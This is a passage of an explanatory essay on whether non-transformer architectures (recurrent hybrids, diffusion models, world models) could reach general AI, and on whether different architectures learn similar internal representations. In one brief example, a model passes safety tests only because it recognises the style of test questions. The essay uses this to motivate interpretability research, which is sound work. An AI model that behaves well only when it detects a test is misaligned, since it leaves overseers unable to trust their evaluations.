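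The table compares some of these models with MiniMax-M2, a transformer from the Chinese company MiniMax.

| Model | Total weights (billions) | Weights used per token (billions) | Layers that combine words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waleffe's hybrid | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4 attention, 24 Mamba-2 |
| Kimi Linear | 48 | 3 | One attention layer in four |
| Largest Qwen3.5 | 397 | 17 | 15 attention, 45 recurrent |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 55 | Attention and Mamba |
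| MiniMax-M2 | 230 | 10 | 62 attention |

All but the first are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network after each attention layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, whose outputs are then added together. MiniMax-M2 has 256 experts in each layer and uses 8 at a time. Developers can therefore add weights without increasing the computation per token proportionally.

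A transformer with experts is still a transformer, because it still combines words through attention. The experts replace only the part that works on each position separately, and they work just as well in a hybrid. Their effect can be large. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that replacing 32 experts with 128 smaller ones raised the score on a mathematics test from 19.6 to 24.1, with the total number of weights and the number used per token unchanged. But neither such gains nor the success of mixture-of-experts models in general shows whether attention is necessary.

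The release of a large hybrid shows that its developer found the design good enough for an expensive training run. Qwen3.5 and the Nemotron models are therefore good evidence for the affordable-cost claim, as long as the class of workable designs includes hybrids that keep some attention. They don't show that a transformer would have done worse, because a model's scores also depend on its data and later training.

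### MiniMax returns to full attention

MiniMax built one of the first very large hybrids, MiniMax-Text-01. It has more than 400 billion weights and, by Wang and colleagues' count, six or seven recurrent layers for each attention layer. For its next series, M2, the company went back to attention in every layer and trained the model on 29.2 trillion tokens. In *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention still had "some way to go before it can definitively beat full attention".

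The company's later technical report says that its earlier hybrids had seemed to match full attention on standard tests, including MMLU and long-text tasks. At larger scale, they were clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts. MiniMax developed tests that took less compute to detect the problem early, but didn't trust them to predict performance at larger sizes or on new kinds of task. This is a strong reason to be cautious about the comparisons above, most of which use standard tests on models smaller than M2.

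The figures that accompany this account come from a different experiment, in which MiniMax took models at M2's scale and replaced some of the full attention with sliding-window attention, which lets each word draw only on a limited stretch of recent text. It then trained these versions further, for up to trillions of tokens. On MMLU, the sliding-window version scored 85.6 and full attention scored 85.5. On a test of finding common words, both scored 99 with 32,000 tokens, but with 128,000 the sliding-window version scored 72 and full attention scored 90. After fine-tuning, the sliding-window version scored 50.2 on fixing real software bugs, compared with 54.7 for full attention, though it did better on some shorter tasks.

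Sliding-window attention has no recurrent memory to carry older text forward, so these results are weak evidence about Kimi Linear and Nemotron, which do. Developers also disagree about how well sliding windows work. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, says that models with sliding windows can match or exceed full attention if each attention unit can learn to give the available words little or no weight. MiniMax tried a related method and still found that performance dropped.

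MiniMax and the Kimi team published their opposite conclusions within days of each other in October 2025. They may disagree because their models used different recurrent layers. In MiniMax-Text-01's layer, Lightning Attention, older memories fade at a fixed rate whatever the text contains, according to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026). Kimi Linear's layer can erase selectively, depending on the text, and the model also has about twice the share of attention layers. Scale may also explain the disagreement. Kimi Linear uses 3 billion weights per token and M2 uses 10 billion, so the Kimi comparison may be too small to reveal the deficit that MiniMax found.

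Software also influenced MiniMax's decision. The company reported problems running linear attention (recurrent layers with a table memory) at low numerical precision, and said these layers lacked built-in support for reusing work when many requests start with the same text. These problems may be temporary, and MiniMax says it is still working on more efficient attention. VentureBeat later reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention, in which each word draws on selected parts of the earlier text. This would change how attention works, but M3 would still be a transformer.

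### Is attention replaceable or indispensable?

Hybrids offer evidence for both sides of the debate. Qwen3.5 omits attention from three-quarters of the layers where a transformer would have it, and the Kimi experiments suggest that this can even improve results. If a design can lose most of its attention layers without harm, attention is unlikely to be the special component that general AI needs. But removing the last few attention layers causes nearly all the loss of recall. In Waleffe's comparison, the score for finding an item among many similar ones was 96 per cent with four attention layers and 5.5 per cent without them.

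The share of layers that use attention is a poor measure of how much a model depends on it. A single attention layer can access every earlier token, so a few may be enough for all the exact retrieval, while the other layers do work that recurrent layers can do with less compute. A hybrid with attention in one layer out of four makes a quarter as many comparisons between tokens as a full transformer, but that number still grows quadratically with the length of the input.

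The two kinds of layer may also do different jobs. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on image generation that uses the Kimi layers, cites a proof that hybrids alternating linear and full attention can, under standard assumptions, solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. They can do this because linear attention can track changes and full attention can recall details. This is consistent with the poor result of the all-attention version in the Kimi ablation. But the proof concerns formal tasks, and nobody has shown that the same division of labour explains the hybrids' scores on ordinary text.

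The evidence suggests that large models currently need a few attention layers, or something else that keeps separate records, for good recall. Enlarging the recurrent memory doesn't seem to be enough, since Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the gains shrink as the memory grows. An attention-free model with a better update rule might still match a transformer's recall. To show this, it would have to do as well as a transformer on the phone-book task and MiniMax's harder reasoning tasks, with both models at 8 billion weights or more.

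### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict them from the tokens on both sides.

Diffusion changes how a language model learns and generates text, but may leave the architecture almost unchanged. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, from scratch. It uses a standard transformer, except that each position can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. Nie and colleagues reported that LLaDA was competitive with Meta's LLaMA3 8B and beat GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse, which is hard for models trained only from left to right.

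The larger claims need some caution. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) says that LLaDA remained behind Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, two strong families of ordinary language models, and describes a better version of LLaDA at the same size. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a model with 100 billion weights and reports results competitive with ordinary models. The developers built this model by converting models already trained to predict the next token, so some of its ability probably comes from that training.

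Companies have also built commercial versions. *Dream 7B* (2025) mentions Mercury Coder, a programming model from Inception Labs, and *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions Google's Gemini Diffusion, whose main attraction is speed. The 2026 paper still describes virtually all language models in production as left-to-right. These models are good evidence that language ability doesn't depend on predicting the next word in order. But the best-documented ones are transformers, so they provide little evidence that other architectures can replace the transformer.

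### What does the transformer's dominance prove?

Training a network one word at a time leaves most of a graphics chip idle, so the same budget pays for a smaller training run. A design that suits the chip gets larger runs and better results, and researchers then spend years tuning it, which widens its lead. Researchers call this the hardware lottery, because a design can succeed by suiting the hardware of its time.

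The transformer's dominance under these conditions is weak evidence that it is superior. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it had a 95 per cent chance of coming to dominate if it were superior, and an 80 per cent chance if it were only as good as its rivals but better suited to the chips. Someone who initially gave each possibility a 50 per cent chance would raise the probability of superiority to only about 54 per cent after seeing the transformer dominate.

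Waleffe's experiments contain a small example of this selection. The original Mamba did nearly as well as Mamba-2 after 1.1 trillion tokens, with an average score of 56.7 against 57.3, but took almost three times as long to train. Waleffe and colleagues left it out of the run with 3.5 trillion tokens mainly because it was slow, so nobody learned how it would have done there. Slow training is an even greater obstacle for the older recurrent networks that can easily track swaps.

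One large company's reported failure can also discourage others. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, wrote that when a major laboratory says an approach doesn't work at scale, "your first instinct is to listen". His team was betting on hybrids, and MiniMax's announcement made him wonder whether they were about to waste a lot of compute. If enough teams react this way, one negative result can keep a design from being tested further, even if the failure was due to a weak recurrent layer or missing software.

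The hardware argument doesn't explain everything. Mamba-2's designers built it for graphics chips, and NVIDIA, which makes the chips, had the money and expertise to train it well. Training for Waleffe's hybrid ran at 29.9 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, almost the same as the transformer's 30.7 per cent. The Mamba-2 model still failed the phone-book task after training on the same amount of text as the transformer, so slow training can't have caused the failure. MiniMax had already paid for a very large hybrid, which gave it good reason to make attention that needs less computation work, but it gave up the design.

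The hardware lottery explains well why recurrent networks that process one word at a time disappeared, but it doesn't explain well why well-funded hybrids still contain attention layers. Attempts to replace attention are recent and few compared with the work on transformers since 2017, so they don't show that replacing it is impossible.

The transformer's dominance is harder to judge because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom disclose the architectures of their leading models in any detail. Some of these models could already be hybrids, or their developers could have tested hybrids at greater scale than anyone else and rejected them. Public information comes mostly from companies that release their models' weights. Raschka observes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that many recent models from these companies combine full attention with sliding windows or linear layers.

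### The 2020 question, six years later

The 2020 debate was about whether many other architectures would be found, within five years, to improve substantially with size. On a literal reading, they were. By the end of 2025, xLSTM had improved steadily up to 7 billion weights, Mamba-2 had matched a transformer on most short tests at 8 billion weights, and hybrids had passed 400 billion weights. But "many" overstates their variety, because most of these designs belong to one family of recurrent networks with updates simple enough to train in parallel. They also share the transformer's deep stack of layers.

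The sceptic who thought the focus on architecture was misplaced expected recurrent networks to show the same pattern of improvement as transformers, but at a lower level of performance. The new recurrent designs have done better than that at predicting text, where they are about as good as transformers for the same compute. But attention-free models have done worse than the sceptic expected on recall, where they do well on short phone books and fail on longer ones, rather than trailing transformers by a constant amount.

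Whether a design without any attention can replace the transformer at the largest scale remains open. The controlled comparisons of attention-free models stop at about 8 billion weights, and the developers who went on to build models fifty times larger added some attention back.

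## Does general AI need a different kind of learning system?

Developers trained nearly all the language models compared so far to predict missing or upcoming words, then froze the weights. If this way of learning can't lead to general AI, replacing attention with a recurrent memory won't help, and all the designs in the class will fall short. Nobody has shown whether a transformer can reach general AI, though the best systems improved very quickly in 2026.

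### What an architecture comparison leaves out

Developers can change a learning system without changing its architecture. They can choose a different training objective, different data, or whether the weights keep changing once people start to use the system. LLaDA, for example, is a transformer that learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Chatbot developers usually keep the same network but add reinforcement learning, so the model is no longer only imitating text. It tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

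The experiments with xLSTM and Mamba changed the architecture and kept the same objective, the same data and the practice of freezing the weights after training. This makes them fair tests of architecture, but they can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

### Learning after training ends

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that most current AI systems don't have it by default. A language model, for example, won't remember an earlier conversation unless it has some added form of memory.

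Developers can give a model a longer context or a database of notes, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks this preserves information without building new understanding. Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues this with a thought experiment. A network learns an Atari game by trial and error, and its weights change over a million steps. A transformer watches and learns to predict each move, and then its developers freeze its weights. The transformer may be able to copy a beginner or an expert. But to copy the process of improvement, it would have to reproduce with fixed weights what a million updates did to the other network. Byrnes thinks no practical transformer could do this.

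Byrnes gives a similar example for language, in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and later put several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model couldn't build on what the books teach. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to work through these steps again for every token it writes, in a fixed number of layers. A student's brain changes as she studies the same books for a month, so by the fourth week she easily understands sentences that meant nothing to her in the first.

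Some readers objected that a model could write itself notes, such as an explanation of matrices that suits its own early layers, then read them back and continue from there. The stored keys and values would then substitute for changed weights. Byrnes replied that such notes are just more textbook, so a model that can't understand the textbook won't understand them either.

The proofs about chain of thought give the objectors limited support. With a long enough chain, a transformer can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time, including training another network. Byrnes accepts that a model could emulate a computer step by step in its context, but considers this unrealistic. The disagreement is therefore about how much computation this would take and what models learn to do in practice. The linear algebra experiment would be a good test, but Byrnes says nobody has run it.

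In the meantime, he points to indirect signs. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, models do worse in unusual private codebases, and mathematicians haven't seen models invent useful new concepts. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. Both observations can be true, because a model could solve a hard problem with existing concepts without being able to invent the concepts that found a new field. But the difference between these two abilities is getting harder to describe precisely.

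Even if Byrnes is right, the problem is the frozen weights, not the transformer's architecture. An xLSTM with frozen weights would have the same problem, and a transformer whose weights kept changing might not. Byrnes warns against reading the post as proof that language models can't scale to superintelligence, since a developer could write a program that gathers new experience and retrains the model on it. Such retraining is difficult, partly because training on new material can erase old abilities. One reader pointed to a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which a network reads a document and immediately produces changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning, which for him means building each new layer of understanding on the last, for years if necessary.

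### World models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the fault in the objective and the data. In a lecture described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that follows. In symbols,

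s(t+1) = f( s(t), a(t) )

where s is the state and a is the action. A robot about to move a full glass could run f on several possible movements, see that one of them ends in a spill, and choose another. By applying f to its own predictions, it could plan many steps ahead. LeCun said that almost none of the current systems that act in the world can predict the results of their actions. He wants systems to learn to do so from video, sound and other sensory data. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he also asked for lasting memory, planning, reasoning, and safety that comes from the design instead of later fine-tuning.

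LeCun has a financial interest in this argument because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build world models. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that today's models are useful but will "absolutely" not reach human-level intelligence. Gamble discloses that the investment fund Zetta has invested in AMI. Companies that sell language models have the opposite interest, so confidence from either side is weak evidence.

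LeCun's definition allows f to be a transformer. If a developer trained one on video and actions, it would be a world model in his sense. A language model can also predict what follows an action if someone describes the scene in words, but LeCun thinks text doesn't contain enough about the physical world to make such predictions reliable. That is a serious objection to training on text alone, but not to the idea that many architectures could scale to general AI.

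### Symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects general AI to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and variables, as an ordinary computer program does. For example, the rule for carrying a digit in addition works on numbers of any length because it applies to whatever digit comes next, whereas a network that learned addition from short examples may fail on longer ones.

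At a World Science Festival discussion, a critic of scaling argued that language models are already being merged with classical symbolic AI. The critic said that most of the recent progress has come from the harness, the software around the model, and described that software as symbolic AI, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. The critic took this as an admission that scaling alone has failed.

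The description is partly right. A model that tracks the balls and cups by writing a short program relies on symbolic software for the exact steps. But a Python interpreter already exists and costs little to run. If a transformer with an interpreter were enough for general AI, any other architecture could use an interpreter too, and the claim about affordable cost would still hold. Marcus's position counts against that claim only if the symbols have to be inside the network, in a form that current training can't produce.

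### Two readings of the brain

The human brain is the only general intelligence anyone has examined, and people on both sides use it as evidence. Byrnes doesn't think that language models will scale to general AI, by which he means a system that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He sees the cortex as proof that a better learning system is possible. It consists of roughly a hundred million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers. He expects a future system to need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022.

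The genome argument supports the existence of a short recipe for general intelligence. It doesn't show that the recipe is very different from a transformer's, because a description of the transformer and its training method also fits on a few pages. The weights are large, but they are learned during training, so they are comparable to what a person learns after birth, which is also large.

Jacob Cannell drew nearly the opposite lesson from the brain in 2022. He proposed that the abilities of brains and artificial networks alike depend mainly on

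P = C × T

where C is the computation in one step and T is the number of steps in training, or in a lifetime of learning. For the human brain, he started from about 10^14 signals a second across its synapses. He multiplied this by 100 to compare it with computer chips, which also spend operations on connections that are inactive, and then by the billion seconds in about 30 years. The result is 10^25 operations.

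| System | Cannell's estimate of P (operations) |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 |
| Human brain | 10^25 |

Cannell argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain and that evolution had too little time to add a major new component. In his account, larger brains and longer childhoods let people learn from one another through language, and the rest of the human advantage came from culture. This doesn't imply that the transformer is sufficient. Cannell thought that general AI might need some new algorithms, but that ideas were easy to come up with and the hardware to test them was expensive. He gave general AI a 75 per cent chance of arriving by 2032, based on the trend in compute.

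Cannell's ranking by compute is plausible at a coarse scale, but it fails some finer tests. Waleffe's Mamba-2 model and hybrid used almost the same training compute, but only the hybrid could reliably find an item among many similar ones. A bigger problem is Gundlach's estimate that an old LSTM would need about 1,300 times a transformer's compute to match it, since a factor of only 500 separates the raven from the human in Cannell's table. Cannell restricts his model to "sufficiently flexible and efficient" networks, which would exclude the LSTM, but the ranking is much less useful if one must first know which designs are efficient.

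He also chose the examples himself and ranked their intelligence by informal judgement. Without the multiplication by 100, the human figure would be 10^23, below GPT-3's.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree mainly about how efficiently the brain learns. If we take Chinchilla as the typical model of 2022, Byrnes expects general AI to need about 6 × 10^20 operations, some 17,000 times fewer than Cannell's figure for the brain. People need far less text than language models do, which seems to favour Byrnes. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 6 billion tokens of language by the age of 30, while MiniMax-M2 trained on 29.2 trillion, nearly 5,000 times as many. But Cannell also estimates that a person receives about 10^16 bits of sensory information over the same period, and people may learn much of what they know from it. If so, the comparison supports LeCun's case for sensory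 data more than the case for a new algorithm.

Comparisons between language models and the brain haven't settled the question. Cannell cites studies in which the internal numbers of language models predict activity in the brain's language areas. IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI* describes newer research in which the brain, unlike language models, appeared to predict less at the boundaries between sentences and major phrases. That could save energy, but it isn't evidence that a system that predicts every word can't become generally intelligent.

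### How far have current systems come?

The most relevant recent results come from ARC-AGI-3, because it tests learning in unfamiliar situations. A system has to explore games it has never seen, work out their rules and goals without instructions, and plan its actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and describes the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. With an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, it scored 99.9 per cent. The run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

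The most telling figure in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is Astra's score of 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, which is 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which was misleading because Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

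The gap between harnesses counts against the claim that the harness is symbolic AI, because the adapter supplies memory, not rules. OpenAI had already found in July that similar settings tripled Sol's score. The standard harness seems to lack memory of earlier reasoning.

Astra's results also count against the stronger versions of the other objections. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. So a current system can form a usable world model, at least of a small game, and can work out new rules without changing its weights. But a game is much simpler than a kitchen, and learning one takes far less time than the years of study Byrnes has in mind.

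The scores have risen further since. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a provider's adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using an offline system. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best competition score rose from 24.03 per cent to 91.25 per cent in a year.

A different kind of learning has also done well on those older puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes competitive results from networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining. These networks are part of a wider move towards methods that refine a solution separately for each task, in some cases by adjusting the network's weights. The results are good evidence that learning during the task can be very efficient. But nobody would expect a network of that size to do most intellectual work, which is a reason not to treat such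 puzzles as a test of general AI.

None of these results shows that the transformer has reached general AI, because the benchmark covers only one group of abilities. If a successor to Astra did reach general AI, it would be hard to attribute that to the transformer. OpenAI discloses little about the architecture of its leading models, and the system that scored 99.9 per cent was a network with extensive reinforcement learning and an adapter to manage its memory.

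Forecasts differ widely. LeCun said in April 2026 that within five years, at the very best, people might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level AI. Those who think language models will be sufficient often expect general AI itself in three to five years. Byrnes allows for a wide range of forecasts between these. When someone put the chance of general AI within seven years below 0.1 per cent, assuming that language models fall short, he called this far too confident, but said he would not have objected to "below 20 per cent".

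### How long might a missing breakthrough take?

People who think general AI needs a new paradigm, or basic approach to building AI, often conclude that general AI must be far away. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. By a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, the expected wait for something is about as long as the wait so far. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. Alexander puts the chance that it arrives within three years at 25 per cent. He gives the same chance of an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, arriving within five years.

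A simple assumption produces these numbers. Suppose that today is a random moment in the gap between the transformer and its successor, so that the share of the gap already behind us is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will last more than t further years only if the nine years so far make up less than 9/(9+t) of the whole gap. The probability of that is

P(wait > t) = 9 / (9 + t)

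For t = 3, this is 9/12, or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of an advance within three years. For deep learning, 16 replaces 9, and the chance of an advance reaches 25 per cent after 5.3 years.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance the missing one resembles. The table applies the formula to other landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Advance of similar size | Year | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
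|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

The formula doesn't determine which row is right. Someone who thinks language models lack only a better memory will choose one near the top, and someone who agrees with Byrnes will choose one lower down.

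It also isn't obvious that the present is a random moment. In 2011, a year after Alexander's date for deep learning, the formula would have given a 50 per cent chance of another such advance by 2012, but the next one, the transformer, came in 2017. In 1976, when multi-layer networks were nine years old, it would have given the same figures that Alexander gives for today. The next advance on his list came 34 years later. The formula gave a 21 per cent chance of a wait that long, so this doesn't refute it.

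Counting advances instead gives lower figures. Alexander's list has two advances at least as big as the transformer (deep learning and the transformer itself) in the 59 years since 1967. At that average rate, the chance of another within three years is about 10 per cent. If we count only from 2010, when far more people and money began to enter the field, there has been one in 16 years, and the chance is 17 per cent.

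Alexander would say that these averages understate the current pace, because there are more researchers than ever and AI systems are starting to help them. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. This is reasonable, but it relies on the growth of the field rather than the formula. Under the formula, the chance of a breakthrough in a given year falls as the wait goes on, from 10 per cent now to 8 per cent in three years.

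The next big advance may also not be the one that general AI needs. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it is, the 25 per cent chance falls to about 12 per cent. If general AI needs two more advances as big as the transformer, and such advances arrive once every nine years on average, the chance of getting both within three years is about 4 per cent.

An invention also takes time to put to use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which laboratories have now done. The growth of hybrids supports his view, since they went from 8 billion weights in Waleffe's study to 550 billion in about two years. But hybrids could reuse most of the transformer's software and training methods, and a system that learned continually, or from its own actions, might not be able to.

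The argument may be too cautious in one respect. Byrnes points out that the next paradigm may already exist, perhaps as one of the many obscure research programmes that haven't yet done anything impressive. Alexander could date the transformer to 2017 only because he knew what it led to. If its successor appeared in 2023 and nobody noticed, the only remaining delay is the time it takes to make it work.

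Alexander's main point still holds after most of these corrections. Even a 5 or 10 per cent chance within a few years is too large to dismiss general AI as a distant problem just because language models might fall short. His further claim, that the trend in language models is the best forecast even if they fail, is weaker. He expects that if progress plateaus, laboratories will be confused for a few months, try the proposals they already have, and then carry on at the old pace. That would require one of those proposals to work. After 1967, the next advance on his list took 43 years, though the field had far fewer researchers and much less compute than it has now.

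## Do different architectures learn the same internal representations?

Transformers and recurrent models trained on the same text learn many of the same features and group words similarly. But the overall arrangement of those groups differs, and the models can do the same task through different internal steps. Most of the evidence comes from small models.

Two models with equal loss may have different internal representations, because loss only measures predictions. Suppose two models refuse every dangerous request in a test. One may have learned to recognise danger, and the other to recognise the style of test questions. Only the first would still refuse a dangerous request in an unfamiliar form. Researchers have to examine the models' internals to tell them apart, and most of what they know about the internals of language models comes from transformers.

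### Comparing neighbours

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and the positions in one don't correspond to the positions in the other.

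A common measure of how similarly two networks represent inputs is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. In this invented example, k is 2 and each network represents each word as a single number.

| Word | Position in A | Nearest two in A | Position in B | Nearest two in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | dog, wolf | 5 | dog, car | 0.5 |
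| dog | 2 | cat, wolf | 2 | wolf, cat | 1 |
| wolf | 4 | dog, cat | 0 | dog, cat | 1 |
| car | 10 | bus, train | 8 | bus, cat | 0.5 |
| bus | 11.5 | car, train | 10 | car, train | 1 |
| train | 14 | bus, car | 13 | bus, car | 1 |

Network B has put "cat" near "car", perhaps because of the spelling. The score is 5/6, or 0.83. It would stay the same if all of B's positions doubled, since only the neighbours count. Some neighbours match by chance, so with n inputs, unrelated networks would score k/(n−1) on average, which is 0.4 here. With ten neighbours among 10,000 inputs, the chance score is 0.001.

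*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to argue that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. When language models were given captions and image models were given the matching pictures, the language models that predicted text better also had representations more like those of the image models.

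Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. If this is right, architecture mainly affects how much compute a network needs to reach those representations. But they note that scale may be sufficient without being efficient, so their hypothesis doesn't establish that every design could reach them with a practical amount of compute.

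The agreement between language and image models was also far from complete, reaching only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### How similarity scores mislead

Some other measures compare the whole layout of two representations instead of the neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can score higher on these measures even when they have nothing in common. This is partly because wide representations of a limited number of inputs are more likely to correlate by chance. Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances of a lucky match.

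Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling one network's inputs, so that "cat" in one network might be paired with "train" in the other, and recalculating the score each time. They counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled versions produced. After this correction, the trend towards a shared overall layout largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

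Even agreement about neighbours can depend on how many items are compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number from 1,024 to millions, and agreement between image and language models fell when only a few nearest neighbours were counted for each item. Among 1,024 pictures, a dog's nearest neighbour may be any other dog, but among millions it may have to be the same breed in the same pose. Image and language models may therefore agree about broad categories but not about details. Agreement between models trained on the same type of data remained stable, so this criticism applies less to comparisons between two language models.

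*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that measures based on correlation can mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation. In the case of the two models that refused dangerous requests, if danger and the style of test questions always occur together in the inputs, a similarity score can't show which of them each model has learned. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but denies that they converge on an underlying reality. That dispute matters less here, because researchers could transfer what they know from one architecture to another even if both represented the world in the same distorted way.

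### Transformers and Mamba side by side

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared the transformer Pythia with the state-space model Mamba, at about 1.4 billion weights each, and the transformer Falcon with the state-space model FalconMamba, at about 7 billion each. For each token, the study compared the running list of numbers that residual connections carry from layer to layer.

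The overall layouts of the representations differed sharply. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variation between tokens, while the state-space models spread the variation much more evenly. Attention is the likely cause, because in Jamba2, a hybrid, the dominance of one direction grew after each attention layer and shrank through the Mamba layers that followed.

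The neighbourhoods were much more alike. Using ten neighbours and 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found high overlap between Pythia and Mamba at corresponding depths. Similarity was also much higher in comparisons restricted to one kind of fact, such as capitals or occupations, than in comparisons over general text. Neighbourhoods formed early in training. After about 4 per cent of its training, Pythia's neighbourhoods already resembled those of the finished Mamba about as much as those of the finished Pythia.

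The different layouts seem to matter little for storing facts. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed the directions with the most variation, a simple classifier's accuracy at reading facts fell by about the same amount for both kinds of model. But such tests show only that the information is there, not that the model uses it when it writes.

### Matching individual features

Because features overlap in superposition, a single slot usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites a representation x as

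x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most of the f values are zero for any given token. If one of them is large only on French words, researchers label it a "French" feature.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights and a Mamba model with 130 million. Each autoencoder turned 768 numbers into 24,576 possible features. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it. They also made two other comparisons to judge the result against.

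| Pythia's features compared with those of | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

The last row shows that the method doesn't recover exactly the same features even from the same model. A different random start lowered the average by 0.05, and a different architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent design, the correlations were slightly lower but the pattern was similar.

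This is good evidence that the two architectures share many features, but the gap of 0.02 may understate the real difference. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search covered about 590,000 features in Mamba and 295,000 in the second Pythia. A larger pool gives more chances of a good match, the same problem Gröger and colleagues found with depth.

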